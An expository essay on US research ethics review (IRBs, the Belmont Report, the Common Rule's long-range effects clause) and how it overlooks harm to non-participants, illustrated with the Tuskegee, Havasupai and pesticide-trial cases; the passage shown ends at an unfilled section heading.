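# Harm to Non-Participants: What Research Ethics Review Leaves Out, and Whether AI Development Reviews Should Include It

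## How research on people is reviewed, and whom the review protects

In research ethics review, a committee examines a study on people before the study starts. In the United States the committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and much research cannot begin without its approval. Whether a project needs approval has little to do with how many people it may affect. A sociologist with a federal health grant needs it to interview twenty schoolchildren about drugs, while a company that trains an AI model for millions of users may need no approval at all. The federal rules apply when a researcher deals with particular people or with private information about them. The board protects those people, whom the regulations call human subjects and many researchers now call participants.

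Even among interview studies the rules draw finer lines. Under the current federal text, HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), interviews with adults are exempt if the researcher records the answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone. They are also exempt if disclosure could not reasonably expose the speakers to legal liability or damage their finances, jobs, education or reputation. A researcher who keeps names next to more dangerous answers can still avoid full review, but a board must first check the arrangements for privacy. For interviews with children the exemption is not available. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which issues the version of the rules that most medical researchers follow.)

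### The abuses behind the system

The rules grew out of harm to people inside studies. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a set of standards for judging physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, became the model for many later codes. In the United States, the decisive case was the Tuskegee syphilis study in Alabama. *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), dates its start to 1932, when the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute set out to record how untreated syphilis develops. They enrolled 600 Black men, 399 with the disease and 201 without. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and offered free medical exams, meals and burial insurance in return.

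As the CDC explains in *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*, the 399 men already had late latent syphilis when they joined. The researchers did not infect them, though people often believe they did. The researchers wronged the men by deceiving them and by not offering them penicillin, which by 1943 was the treatment of choice and was becoming widely available. The study ran until 1972, when the Associated Press published a story about it and the government appointed an advisory panel. The panel called the study "ethically unjustified" because its results were "disproportionately meager compared with known risks to human subjects involved".

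That test counts only the risks to the men. Syphilis passes between sexual partners and from a pregnant woman to her child, so leaving the men untreated also put their families at risk. The government acknowledged this in 1975, when it added wives, widows and children to the health programme it had set up for survivors. The last man in the study died in 2004 and the last widow receiving benefits in 2009; ten of the children still receive them, according to the CDC. The best-known case in American research ethics therefore had victims outside the study as well as in it, but the reforms that followed dealt with the people in it.

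### The National Commission and its mandate

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on human experimentation from February to July 1973. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, trace the later reforms to those hearings. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher, had worked on the staff of the commission that resulted from the hearings. The U.S. *National Research Act* (1974) required every institution applying for a federal health grant for research on people to have a review board "to protect the rights of the human subjects". Many institutions already had one before the law required it.

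Congress also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Exactly five of its eleven members had to have experience doing such research; the others came from fields such as law, ethics, theology and public affairs. The commission's main task was to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people, write guidelines based on them, and recommend rules to the health department. Congress required it to consider where research ends and ordinary medical practice begins, how to weigh risks against benefits, how to select subjects, what informed consent means, and how to monitor the boards.

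In a separate section of the Act, Congress directed the Commission to carry out a "special study" of advances in biomedical and behavioural research, including their implications "both for individuals and for society". So Congress gave the boards a duty to protect subjects and made the wider consequences of science a topic for the Commission to study and report on.

The commissioners interpreted their job narrowly, partly for political reasons. Beauchamp and Saghai report that the commissioners worried about doctors who tried unproven treatments on patients outside any study, which could be riskier than well-designed research, but concluded that their sole responsibility was to protect research subjects. One commissioner, the physician Robert Cooke, thought that Congress and organised medicine would have objected so strongly to a mandate covering medical practice that the Commission would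 never have existed. That argument was about patients, so it doesn't show that the commissioners made a considered decision against protecting the public.

### The three Belmont principles

The Commission met 43 times between December 1974 and September 1978. Its best-known product, the Belmont Report, is named after the Smithsonian conference centre where the members worked on it for four days in February 1976. The health department published it in April 1979, and HHS keeps it on its website beside the regulations. The Commission set out three principles in the report and attached a practical requirement to each.

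Respect for persons means that people who can decide for themselves should be free to do so, and that people with less capacity to decide deserve protection. In practice, this requires informed consent, which the Commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A researcher has to tell people what the study involves and what its risks are, make sure they understand, and leave them free to refuse. The Commission thought ordinary medical standards of disclosure were too low for research, because volunteers take on risks that aren't necessary for their treatment. It suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. It used prisoners as an example of how hard the principle can be to apply. Barring them from research denies them a choice, but life in prison may pressure them to agree.

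The Commission treated beneficence as an obligation rather than a kindness, with two rules: do not harm, and maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. Applying these rules requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. A reviewer should consider separately how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, check whether the researcher's estimates fit the known facts, and ask whether the study needs human subjects. The harms may be psychological, physical, legal, social or economic. The Commission also mentioned risks to families and to society at large, though it gave special weight to the immediate subject.

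The third principle, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The Commission recalled that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. It also cited the Tuskegee study, in which researchers used disadvantaged rural Black men to study a disease that was by no means confined to them. Justice therefore requires researchers to select subjects fairly. They should not pick people because they are easy to find or manipulate, and they should turn to adults before children. The principle could be applied to everyone whom research affects, but the Commission applied it chiefly to the choice of subjects.

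### What a review board is and what it can do

In its report on review boards, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published as *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), the Commission started from the premise that investigators should not judge the ethics of their own studies alone, because their interest in gaining knowledge can conflict with their concern for the subjects. It preferred local committees to a regional or national body because local members know the conditions in which the research takes place.

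Today's boards work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation that HHS first published in 1991 and that fifteen other departments and agencies adopted with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed virtually unchanged until a large revision in 2017. A board must have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can call in outside experts, who do not vote. The unaffiliated member comes closest to giving outsiders a voice, but the rule does not make that person a representative of the public.

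A board can approve a study within its jurisdiction, require changes, or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher reply. It can send someone to watch how researchers obtain consent, and it can suspend or end its approval if the researchers depart from its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. Senior officials at the university or hospital may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not let one proceed without the board's approval. One experienced member can review and approve many low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject them.

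The grounds for a decision are much narrower than the powers. As the text from HHS has it, a board must find that:

- the study minimises risks to subjects, and those risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is fair;
- the researchers will seek consent and document it, unless the board waives this;
- where appropriate, there are provisions for monitoring safety and protecting privacy.

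All of these concern subjects, and a further sentence directs boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Institutions do need procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others". The word "others" gives outsiders some limited coverage, but this duty arises after approval and applies only once something has gone wrong.

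### Which research the boards cover

The Common Rule applies to research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, including research abroad. The Food and Drug Administration has similar regulations for studies of the medical products it oversees, so a company testing a new drug usually needs a review board's approval even if it funds the study itself. Review of other research is largely voluntary. Many universities send all their research on people to the same board, whoever funds it. A private firm with no federal money and no medical product may have no federal duty to have its research reviewed.

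This coverage may shrink a little, because HHS is considering a revision that would widen the exemptions for certain low-risk research and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study plan.

### Who counts as a participant

Whether the Common Rule covers a project usually depends on two definitions, and the project must meet both. The first defines research as "a systematic investigation", including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The rule explicitly excludes journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security operations.

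A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" who is conducting research does at least one of two things:

- "obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the individual", and then uses, studies or analyses them; or
- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens".

A biospecimen is a sample such as blood or tissue. An intervention can be a physical procedure, like drawing blood, or a change made to someone's surroundings for research. An interaction is any communication or personal contact. Private information is information that people reasonably expect to stay private, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows or can readily find out whose it is.

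Suppose forty volunteers in a trial try a new sleeping pill and report how they slept. The volunteers are participants. If one of them drives to work still drowsy and hits another car, the other driver is not a participant, however bad the injuries. But if the researcher also asks each volunteer whether their partner takes medication for depression, and writes the partner's name beside the answer, the partner becomes a human subject too, despite never taking the pill or meeting the researcher. The definition of a human subject depends on whether the researcher has contact with a person or collects information about them, not on whether the research endangers them.

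In the second example, a researcher studies ten thousand hospital records, without contacting any patients, to work out a formula for choosing which patients get a follow-up call after they go home. If the records include names, all ten thousand patients are human subjects, though an exemption may apply. If the hospital removes the names and any other details that would readily identify the patients before handing over the records, none of them is a human subject. Either way, the definition excludes next year's patients, who will get a call or not depending on the formula and may have the most at stake.

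### Costs that fall on outsiders

Economists call effects like these externalities, meaning costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people who did not choose it and who neither receive nor pay anything for them. For example, a household that heats with a wood stove pays for the logs and enjoys the warmth, while the smoke drifts next door and keeps awake a neighbour with asthma, who gets nothing in return. Externalities can also be good. The Commission pointed out in a footnote to the Belmont Report that a vaccination protects society as well as the person who has it.

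People deciding whether to go ahead with something have little reason to count its harmful externalities. The household compares the price of logs with the warmth and leaves out the neighbour's sleep. Research review corrects a similar problem for participants, who might otherwise bear risks for somebody else's discovery. Consent lets them refuse, and the board checks that the risk is worth asking them to take. The driver hit by the drowsy volunteer had no chance to refuse, and none of the criteria for approving the trial mentions a risk to that driver.

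## What the Belmont Report and the rules after it say about harm to society

In the text that HHS publishes, the Belmont Report names three groups that research may harm or benefit: the subjects, their families and "society at large". The common claim that the report ignores society is therefore wrong. A fairer complaint is that it names society but gives review boards no way to take it into account.

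### Society in the Belmont Report

Right after naming the three groups, the Commission described the test in earlier codes and federal regulations, which required the expected benefit to the subject plus the expected benefit to society from the knowledge to outweigh the risks to the subject. This test counts benefits to society but not harms to it. The Commission then wrote that effects on the immediate subject "will normally carry special weight", but that other people's interests may occasionally be enough by themselves to justify a study's risks, provided the researchers protect the subjects' rights. It concluded that beneficence requires protecting subjects from harm and also being concerned about the benefits that everyone would lose if the research did not happen.

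By the end of the passage, the Commission no longer mentions risks to society. Saying that the subject's interests normally carry "special weight" implies that other interests carry some weight, and a board in 1979 could have taken this as permission to reject a study that endangered the neighbours. But in this passage the Commission used other people's interests only as a reason for exposing a subject to risk.

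The Belmont Report's practical advice on assessing risks and benefits is all about subjects. The Commission wrote that a review committee uses the assessment to determine whether "the risks that will be presented to subjects are justified". The section closes with five considerations. Researchers must never treat subjects brutally, and they should reduce risks to those the study needs. Boards should demand a strong justification where serious impairment is possible, and a separate one for using vulnerable people. The consent process should set out the relevant risks and benefits. The section gives no advice on how to estimate a danger to the public, whom to consult about it or how much it should count.

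The Belmont Report divides the obligation of beneficence between two groups. Investigators and their institutions must think ahead about the benefits and risks of particular projects. For scientific research in general, "members of the larger society" must recognise the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge and of new medical, psychotherapeutic and social procedures. The report doesn't explain how they are to do this. The two duties are also hard to separate, because the long-term risks of science in general come from particular projects, and the people running a project know the most about it.

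The Commission did consider, in one place, what happens after a study ends. In its discussion of justice, it wrote that when publicly funded research leads to new therapies, those therapies should not go only to people who can afford them. Most of the people this would benefit will never have been subjects. However, the passage is about sharing benefits fairly, not protecting people from harm, and no approval criterion corresponds to it.

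In a footnote, the Commission also declined to make policy on social experimentation, saying that its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. It left the matter to a successor body. In a social experiment, a government might change the terms of a benefit for some recipients to see what happens. Such a study may be designed to change policy for everyone, so its wider effects are hard to dismiss as remote.

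Belmont gave no procedure partly because, unlike most of the Commission's reports, it contained no specific recommendations for the department to carry out. The Commission put the recommendations that applied to review boards in the companion report.

### The long-range effects clause in 1978

The Commission finished that companion report in September 1978, about seven months before Belmont appeared. The limit on what boards may consider therefore came from the same commissioners who were responsible for Belmont's sentence about society, not from later officials.

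In the version that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published, the limit is in the commentary on the test of reasonable risk, not in the recommendation. The Commission wrote there that boards should count only the risks and benefits that may result from conducting the research. For instance, if a patient in a trial would have received the same therapy anyway, the risks of that therapy are not risks of the trial.

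Under the next exclusion, the long-range effects clause, boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within their purview. The Commission gave the example of research influencing public policy that affects a segment of the population.

In the same sentence, the Commission added that such consequences "may be relevant to a policy decision by an institution" about whether to approve the research, and that the board "may advise institutional authorities in such cases".

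Suppose a university team wants to interview single parents to find out whether they return to work sooner when the state pays them benefits for a shorter time. The board asks whether the interviews could hurt the parents who take part. One member points out that a legislature might use the results to cut payments for all single parents in the state. Under the Commission's scheme, the board leaves this concern out of its vote, but it can write to the university's leaders, who can decide that the university should not do the study.

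This arrangement did not require the board to advise the institution or the institution to consider the advice, and the Commission gave neither of them a standard for judging. A university may also be a poor judge of research that brings it grants and prestige. Still, the arrangement gave someone with the power to refuse research a recognised reason to consider the public.

Two smaller provisions in the 1978 report also concerned people other than the subjects. The Commission wanted boards to consult community bodies with interests in the areas that proposed research would affect. It also wanted researchers seeking consent to tell prospective subjects about any additional costs to "third parties" that might result from participation. The matching item in today's Common Rule covers only additional costs to the subject.

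### From commentary to regulation

The department proposed new rules in August 1979 and issued them in January 1981. The preamble to *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (HHS, 1981) summarised the Commission's recommendations. The Commission had put the long-range effects clause in its commentary, but the summary put it among the criteria for approval, in brackets after the requirement on risks and benefits. The summary also left out the second half of the clause, which covered the institution's policy decision and the board's power to advise.

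HHS didn't explain the omission. It may have been made for brevity, since the preamble reduces pages of recommendations to a few lines each. An institution can still refuse a study that its board has approved, so a university can turn down the benefits study because of what a legislature might do with it. But the preamble left out the Commission's suggestion that this is a proper thing for an institution to consider, and that the board might be the one to raise it.

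The clause attracted little public comment. HHS received more than 500 comments in total on the 1978 recommendations and the 1979 proposal, and over a third dealt with the requirements for review and approval. A few commenters found the clause unclear and wanted HHS to delete it. A few others supported the proposed assessment of risks and benefits and agreed that boards should not consider long-range effects. HHS did not report any commenter arguing that boards should protect the public from the uses of research.

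Commenters cared much more about a proposal that boards should check whether a study's methods suited its objectives. Many objected that boards lacked the expertise, and some warned that the requirement could undermine academic freedom. HHS withdrew the proposal, saying that peer review already covered this. It kept the long-range effects clause and said that it had clarified its intent in response to the confusion. It wrote that boards should consider the risks and benefits of conducting the research, not "the possible long-range effects of research on public policy". This restates the rule without giving a reason for it. It is also narrower than the decision HHS announced on the next page, which excludes the effects of "applying knowledge gained in the research" in general. Those effects would include a weapon or an insurance test as well as a law.

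The 2017 revision of the Common Rule kept the sentence, and it is still in force. Under the current text, a board should not consider such effects, with public policy still the example, "as among those research risks that fall within the purview of its responsibility". The rule does not define "long-range", so each board has to decide whether an effect expected next year qualifies.

The other approval criteria already leave out the driver whom a drowsy volunteer hits. That accident would result from conducting the sleeping-pill trial, whereas the clause excludes harm from applying a study's findings, even harm to subjects. In *Third-Party Risks in Research*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2007) concludes that boards may ignore every outcome-related risk, meaning every risk that comes from a study's findings, including risks to participants. Suppose a woman gives blood for a study of a gene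 common in her ethnic group, and insurers later use the results to charge the whole group more. The review board had no duty to consider her loss, even though she was a participant.

### Where the rules mention other people

The 1981 HHS rule already included a duty to report unanticipated problems that put "others" at risk, but it let a board suspend a study for unexpected serious harm only if the harm was "to subjects". If a volunteer in a vaccine trial infected a neighbour, the board would hear about it, but the harm to the neighbour would not in itself be a listed ground for suspending the trial. In practice the board would probably find a ground, since a virus that spreads unexpectedly is likely to change the risks to the volunteers too.

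Fetuses have stronger protection. A separate part of the regulations covers research on pregnant women and requires the board to weigh the risk to the fetus before the study starts. Hausman calls this the one exception in which boards are supposed to protect a third party, and he takes it as a tacit admission that risks to outsiders often resemble risks to participants. A drug reaches the fetus through the woman's body, so a board that has studied the danger to her already has much of the evidence it needs to judge the danger to the fetus.

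### Why the limit was drawn

Neither the Commission in its commentary nor HHS in its reply gave a reason for the clause, so any explanation must be inferred from the surrounding record. The closest evidence is the sentence about therapies that patients would receive anyway. Both exclusions limit the risks a board considers to those a person takes on by joining a study. A board needs to assess those risks to judge whether researchers may fairly ask someone to take part, and they are hard to estimate even without forecasting what legislatures or companies will do. Hausman similarly argues that balancing risks to participants against the importance of knowledge is vague and difficult, and that a short list of relevant risks makes it more manageable. However, he was reconstructing the rule's logic, not reporting what its drafters said.

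#### The special study of new technology

Congress had also assigned the wider question to the Commission as a separate special study, under section 203 of the National Research Act. The results appeared in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979), about five weeks after Belmont. The Commission traced section 203 to resolutions that Senator Walter Mondale had sponsored in 1968 and 1971, and the underlying worries at least to 1945, "the year of Hiroshima". It also had a recent example in scientists' new ability to combine DNA from different organisms. Even those closest to the work had hardly foreseen the public alarm that followed.

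The Commission paid for three pieces of work. Between February and August 1976, a panel of 121 consultants filled in a series of postal questionnaires. The organisers based each round on the previous round's answers, so that panellists could compare their views anonymously and change them. Pollsters asked a random sample of 1,679 adults a parallel set of questions. Finally, 25 scientists and scholars met for four days to discuss case studies.

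Both the panel and the public thought that biomedical and behavioural advances since the Second World War had been mostly beneficial, and they expected this to continue. They thought some fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated, and few wanted anything like a moratorium. But both also favoured new institutions to monitor technologies as they developed and draw attention to the social problems they caused.

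The Commission therefore recommended an advisory commission, independent of government agencies and private institutions and not dominated by health professionals. Its members would try to anticipate the effects of new technologies before they spread, and would encourage the public to take part in decisions. They would help society "to decide who should decide" the issues rather than settle them themselves.

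This fits the passage in Belmont that makes the larger society responsible for the long-term risks of science. The Commission had two tasks, and it proposed boards for the people in each study and a national commission for the effects of technology. It is reasonable to infer that the commissioners kept long-range effects away from boards because of the special study, but the record doesn't show this. If the inference is right, the plan had a weak point, because the advisory commission could not stop a study, and the boards, which could, were not to consider its long-range effects. Only the institution could both consider those effects and stop a study, and HHS dropped the institution's part from its summary.

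#### The social scientists' campaign

Another explanation is that the clause was meant to protect researchers from political censorship. Sociologists and political scientists often hope to influence policy. A board allowed to weigh the effects of research on policy could block a study because its members disliked the policy it might support.

Social scientists feared this sort of thing. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag 2009) recounts that they were complaining about boards as early as 1966, when the Public Health Service first required prior review. The Society for the Study of Social Problems thought local committees would be too sensitive to "political and personal considerations". The anthropologist Margaret Mead rejected the whole idea, arguing that anthropologists have informants, not subjects. At the Commission's hearings in 1977, before the commissioners wrote the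 clause, every sociologist who testified had reservations about board review or opposed it outright.

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, and Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's review board, led the best-known campaign, but it came too late to have produced the clause. Pool had been angry since 1975, when MIT's board told a colleague not to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing. But he and Pattullo became prominent critics only after the department published its draft rules in August 1979, nine months after the clause appeared in print.

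Pattullo also proposed that research on legally competent people should need no prior review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on their persons, or the withholding of resources they were used to or needed. By November 1979, twelve scholarly and educational associations had endorsed the idea. HHS did not adopt the proposal, but in 1981 it exempted most surveys and interviews. The long-range effects clause would not have helped Pool's colleague, because MIT's board worried that the interviews might be used as evidence against the activists themselves.

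The campaigners' reasoning supports the clause. Pattullo accepted that talking to researchers can hurt people, and he called the possible harm in most social research "the necessary price for a free society". He compared social scientists to the reporters who uncovered Watergate. If a free society must tolerate interviews that humiliate the interviewee, it presumably must also tolerate findings that change people's minds about welfare. This reasoning may have made HHS more willing to keep the clause in 1981, but that is conjecture; the grievances Schrag records are about having to undergo review and how boards judged risks to interviewees.

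#### The Georgia co-payment experiment

The Commission's example, policy affecting a segment of the population, also resembles the plan challenged in *Crane v. Mathews*, a lawsuit of the time. In September 1975 Georgia asked the federal government for permission to charge Medicaid patients for care that the law required the state to provide free. (Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes.) Patients would pay $2 for most visits to a doctor and up to $25 towards the first day of a hospital stay (Judge Moye, 1976). The state called this an experiment to see whether charges would discourage "marginally needed" care. Two patients sued on behalf of all the state's Medicaid recipients.

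Judge Moye temporarily blocked the scheme in December 1975, but then refused a preliminary injunction. The judge was "quite certain" that some people might go without food or less necessary treatment to afford the charges, but found the evidence of such harm too speculative to justify stopping the project. According to *Health Care Cost Containment Experiments*, which examines three lawsuits over such schemes, the Georgia court later accepted a different argument from the patients. It held that the rules on human subjects applied, so a review board had to examine the experiment before it began.

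The case arose while the Commission was at work, and officials may have wanted the clause in order to keep review boards out of welfare policy, but the evidence for this is thin. The Commission did not mention the case when it explained the clause, and neither did HHS when it answered comments on the clause in 1981. The clause would also have been a poor remedy, because it covers only what happens when someone applies the findings, and the patients in Georgia stood to lose money and care during the experiment itself. In March 1982, with the clause already in force, HHS (1982) was still explaining why Medicaid cost-sharing projects needed a waiver from the human subjects rules. Without one, each project would have had to go through a review board.

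### Counting the value of knowledge but not its harm

The most direct objection to the clause is that it lets future uses of the knowledge count in favour of a study but not against it. A board must ask whether the importance of the expected knowledge justifies the risks to participants, and knowledge is usually important because of what people can do with it.

In the study of ten thousand hospital records, a researcher derives a formula for choosing which patients get a follow-up call. If the records carry names and no exemption applies, a board may have to weigh the project. The researcher can point to the patients whose complications a nurse will catch in time, and the board can treat this as a sign of the study's importance. A board member might also notice that the formula will tend to pass over patients who have rarely seen a doctor, because their records are thin. Those patients may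 lose calls they would have received under the old system, but the member should leave this harm out of the weighing because it is an effect of applying the knowledge.

The imbalance predates the clause. Schrag reports that the department, in regulations it proposed in October 1973, already weighed risks to the individual against benefits to that individual or "the importance of the knowledge to be gained". The Commission kept this comparison in 1978 and then expressly excluded the harm that the knowledge might do.

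Hausman, who opposes widening the boards' remit, bases his answer on the word "importance". On his reading, the board judges only how important the knowledge is, without weighing its benefits to society, and dangerous knowledge can be as important as any other. The physics behind nuclear weapons was important regardless of what people built with it. Hausman accepts that the rule therefore "presumes that knowledge is always a good thing", but doubts that its drafters believed this. He writes that humans might be better off if scientists had never learned how to make nuclear weapons. He thinks the drafters made boards presume that knowledge is good because boards are not there to set science policy.

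Hausman's reading makes the rule coherent but does not fit the history very well. In Belmont, the Commission described the earlier federal test as counting the "anticipated benefit to society in the form of knowledge". It seems to have thought of knowledge as a benefit, and a benefit can shrink once the harm is subtracted. The reading is also hard to apply to practical research. A board would struggle to explain why a formula for follow-up calls is important without mentioning the patients it would help, and then the patients it would hurt are just as relevant.

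Some people who work in research oversight draw the opposite conclusion from the same word. Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of PRIM&R, an organisation for people in that field, asked in a blog post whether it was time to remove the clause. Hurley was writing mainly about AI research, and mentioned a Stanford review that requires researchers to address possible harm to society before they receive funding. But Hurley also cited the gunman who murdered ten Black people in a Buffalo grocery store in May 2022 and used genetics research to "justify" his racism.

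In a comment below the post, a reader who seems to have served on a review board argued that boards need not wait for a new rule, because they already have to evaluate the importance of the knowledge a study would produce, and "in some cases, that 'importance' will be negative". The reader said many board members would hesitate over a study so weak that it was likely to produce false results, because false results reduce what people know. The reader saw no reason not to also count it against a sound study if people will foreseeably lose benefits, go to prison or face discrimination as a result.

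The wording leaves a little room for this, because the clause removes long-range effects only from the "research risks" that a board considers, and a board that marks down a study's importance is, strictly speaking, not counting a risk. But the board would still be weighing the same long-range effects, and it is hard to believe that HHS meant to allow that. In 1981 HHS told boards to leave effects on public policy out of their evaluation of benefits as well as risks. A board that rejected the benefits study because a legislature might cut payments would be disobeying that instruction, even if it recorded the decision as a judgement about importance.

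The same reader gave the best argument for caution. At a PRIM&R meeting some years earlier, it had become clear that some board staff would consider research harmful if it could support the case for gun control. Others would presumably think it harmful to suppress such research. The two groups could agree on what a study would find and still disagree about whether the finding would hurt anyone, and the reader saw no clear basis for settling that disagreement.

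## Three ways research can harm people who are not in it

Whether gun control research does harm depends partly on what someone thinks of gun control. Whether a trial drug can reach a baby through its mother's milk does not depend on anyone's politics. The phrase "third-party risk" covers both, but a reviewer would need different evidence to judge each of them and would have different ways of reducing the danger. It helps to separate three kinds of harm to non-participants:

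- process-related harm to bystanders, which the researchers' own procedures cause while the study is running;
- outcome-related harm to identifiable groups, such as a family or a tribe, which comes from the findings once people hear of them;
- the long-range effects of applying knowledge, which occur when someone uses the findings to make a policy or a product.

In *Third-Party Risks in Research*, Hausman distinguishes process-related harms from outcome-related ones, and credits the philosopher Sissela Bok with making the same distinction in 1979. A harm is process-related if it would happen whatever the study found. The drowsy volunteer's crash is process-related because it happens whether or not the sleeping pill works.

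Jonathan Kimmelman, a medical ethicist at McGill University, makes almost the same distinction but concentrates on harm from doing the research. He came to the subject through gene therapy, in which patients can shed the viruses that carry the new genes. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop at the federal Office for Human Research Protections, includes his definition of bystander risk. The definition covers harm to identifiable people or groups, other than the subjects, that is "a direct consequence of the research activities", but not harm from the knowledge gained or its application. When another speaker asked whether the chief executive of a drug company counted as a third party, Kimmelman said no, because only the findings could hurt the executive.

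The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US health secretary, divides the outcomes of research into two kinds in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Direct effects come from a study's findings or from the way researchers publish them, and include stigma and loss of privacy. Long-range effects come from applying the knowledge, and the committee sets them aside as "speculative and often highly contingent".

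Hausman thinks the long-range effects clause excludes every outcome-related risk, while SACHRP thinks it excludes only the distant ones. The wording better supports SACHRP's reading. If a newspaper reports a study and a family's neighbours start avoiding them, the effect is hardly long-range, and it is a stretch to say that the neighbours are "applying" knowledge. On either reading, though, the approval criteria require a board to weigh the family's loss only if the family took part.

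### Bystanders in a pesticide trial

Cockroach allergen may be the most important risk factor for asthma in inner-city homes. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) planned a one-year trial of cockroach extermination in 60 infested rental homes in North Carolina. University researchers would set insecticide bait in some homes. Others would each be treated under a 12-month contract by one of five commercial pest-control companies, chosen at random. The remaining homes would get no extermination, for comparison.

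DecenTrialz's *Cockroach allergen reduction by extermination alone in low income urban homes* required consent from only one adult in each home. A flatmate or a toddler could therefore live with the insecticide for a year without anyone asking the flatmate or the toddler's parent for permission. Living with the treatment would not in itself make either of them a participant, but the researchers planned to survey residents, and anyone who answered would probably be one.

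Research in one home may also affect the neighbours. In the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Researchers' Responsibilities* (2005), a committee on housing research warned that treating one flat for pests can drive them into others, and suggested that researchers might treat the whole building instead. SACHRP adds that staff who visit a home may see evidence of abuse or neglect, which could have legal consequences for someone who never joined the study.

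All these risks are process-related. Even if the trial showed that extermination does not lower allergen levels, the toddler would have been near the same insecticide and the neighbours would have the same cockroaches. NIEHS published a plan, not a record of injuries, so the trial illustrates who may be at risk but not how often anyone gets hurt.

The risk also has to come from the research. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* (Resnik, 2008) describes a study that the US Environmental Protection Agency began in 2004 to measure young children's contact with pesticides at home. The investigators recruited families who already used a lot of pesticide, and they did not ask anyone to start or continue using it. Critics accused them of paying parents to expose their children, and the agency cancelled the study in 2005. If the investigators' account is right, the study did not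 create the danger that the pesticide posed to a grandmother living in one of those homes.

At the 2021 workshop, speakers disagreed about whether to consider only bystanders who can be identified. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIEHS, favoured this limit because protecting people whom nobody can identify starts to resemble making policy for the general public. The limit is awkward in cases like one OHRP records, where a clinic might send someone home before an anaesthetic has worn off and that person's driving might kill a stranger. Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, argued that risks arising from participants' behaviour could not be limited to identifiable people. Shah seems right, because a researcher can predict that a drowsy driver endangers other road users without knowing any of their names.

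### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 members in Arizona (Sterling, 2011, *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*). *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reports that diabetes affects 45 percent of the men and half of the women. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help with the disease. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the tribe would not be interested in that.

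Blood collection began in 1990. Martin had written to the Tribal Council about a diabetes project, but the consent form, which about 100 people signed, gave the purpose as studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". From 1991 to 1994, a new collector asked only for spoken consent. Sterling writes that everyone who gave blood believed it was solely for diabetes research, but the psychiatrist who ran the first collection recalled also mentioning schizophrenia and depression when explaining the project.

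The researchers found that the Havasupai did not have a genetic link to diabetes known from another tribe, but they and others kept using the blood. *Ethical issues in Genetics Research* reports a total of more than 200 samples and more than 20 academic papers, including work on schizophrenia, alcoholism, inbreeding and the tribe's geographic origins. An article that the Genetic Literacy Project summarises on its website disputes part of this account, denying that Markow ever examined the DNA for anything except standard, generic markers. The university settled in 2010, so no trial resolved the question. It agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, return the blood, and provide other help, including scholarships.

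Sterling treats the case mainly as a failure of informed consent, and for the people who gave blood it was one. But in a tribe of 650, most people probably gave none. A paper reporting high rates of inbreeding among the Havasupai describes a woman who refused to give blood as much as her cousin who agreed. A better consent form would have let the cousin refuse the later studies, but it would not have protected the woman if enough of her relatives had agreed to them. The Tribe sued, as did individual members, and Judge Johnsen considered the case on appeal in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation*.

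Stigma is an outcome-related harm, because it depends on what the papers reported. So is the distress over research suggesting that the tribe's ancestors had migrated from Asia, which contradicted its core beliefs about its origin. Drabiak-Syed explains that blood has great spiritual and cultural value for the Havasupai, so misusing it harms the tribe as well as the donor. This part of the complaint is process-related by Hausman's test, because the harm would have occurred even if the later studies had found nothing and had never been published.

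Hausman concedes that the distinction is "not perfectly sharp", and the organisers of the 2021 workshop had trouble with it too. They had ruled out discussing people whose risks come from the knowledge gained, but one of the opening speakers presented a case based on the Havasupai, in which the findings might stigmatise community members who had not taken part.

### Research on Arab culture and military interrogation

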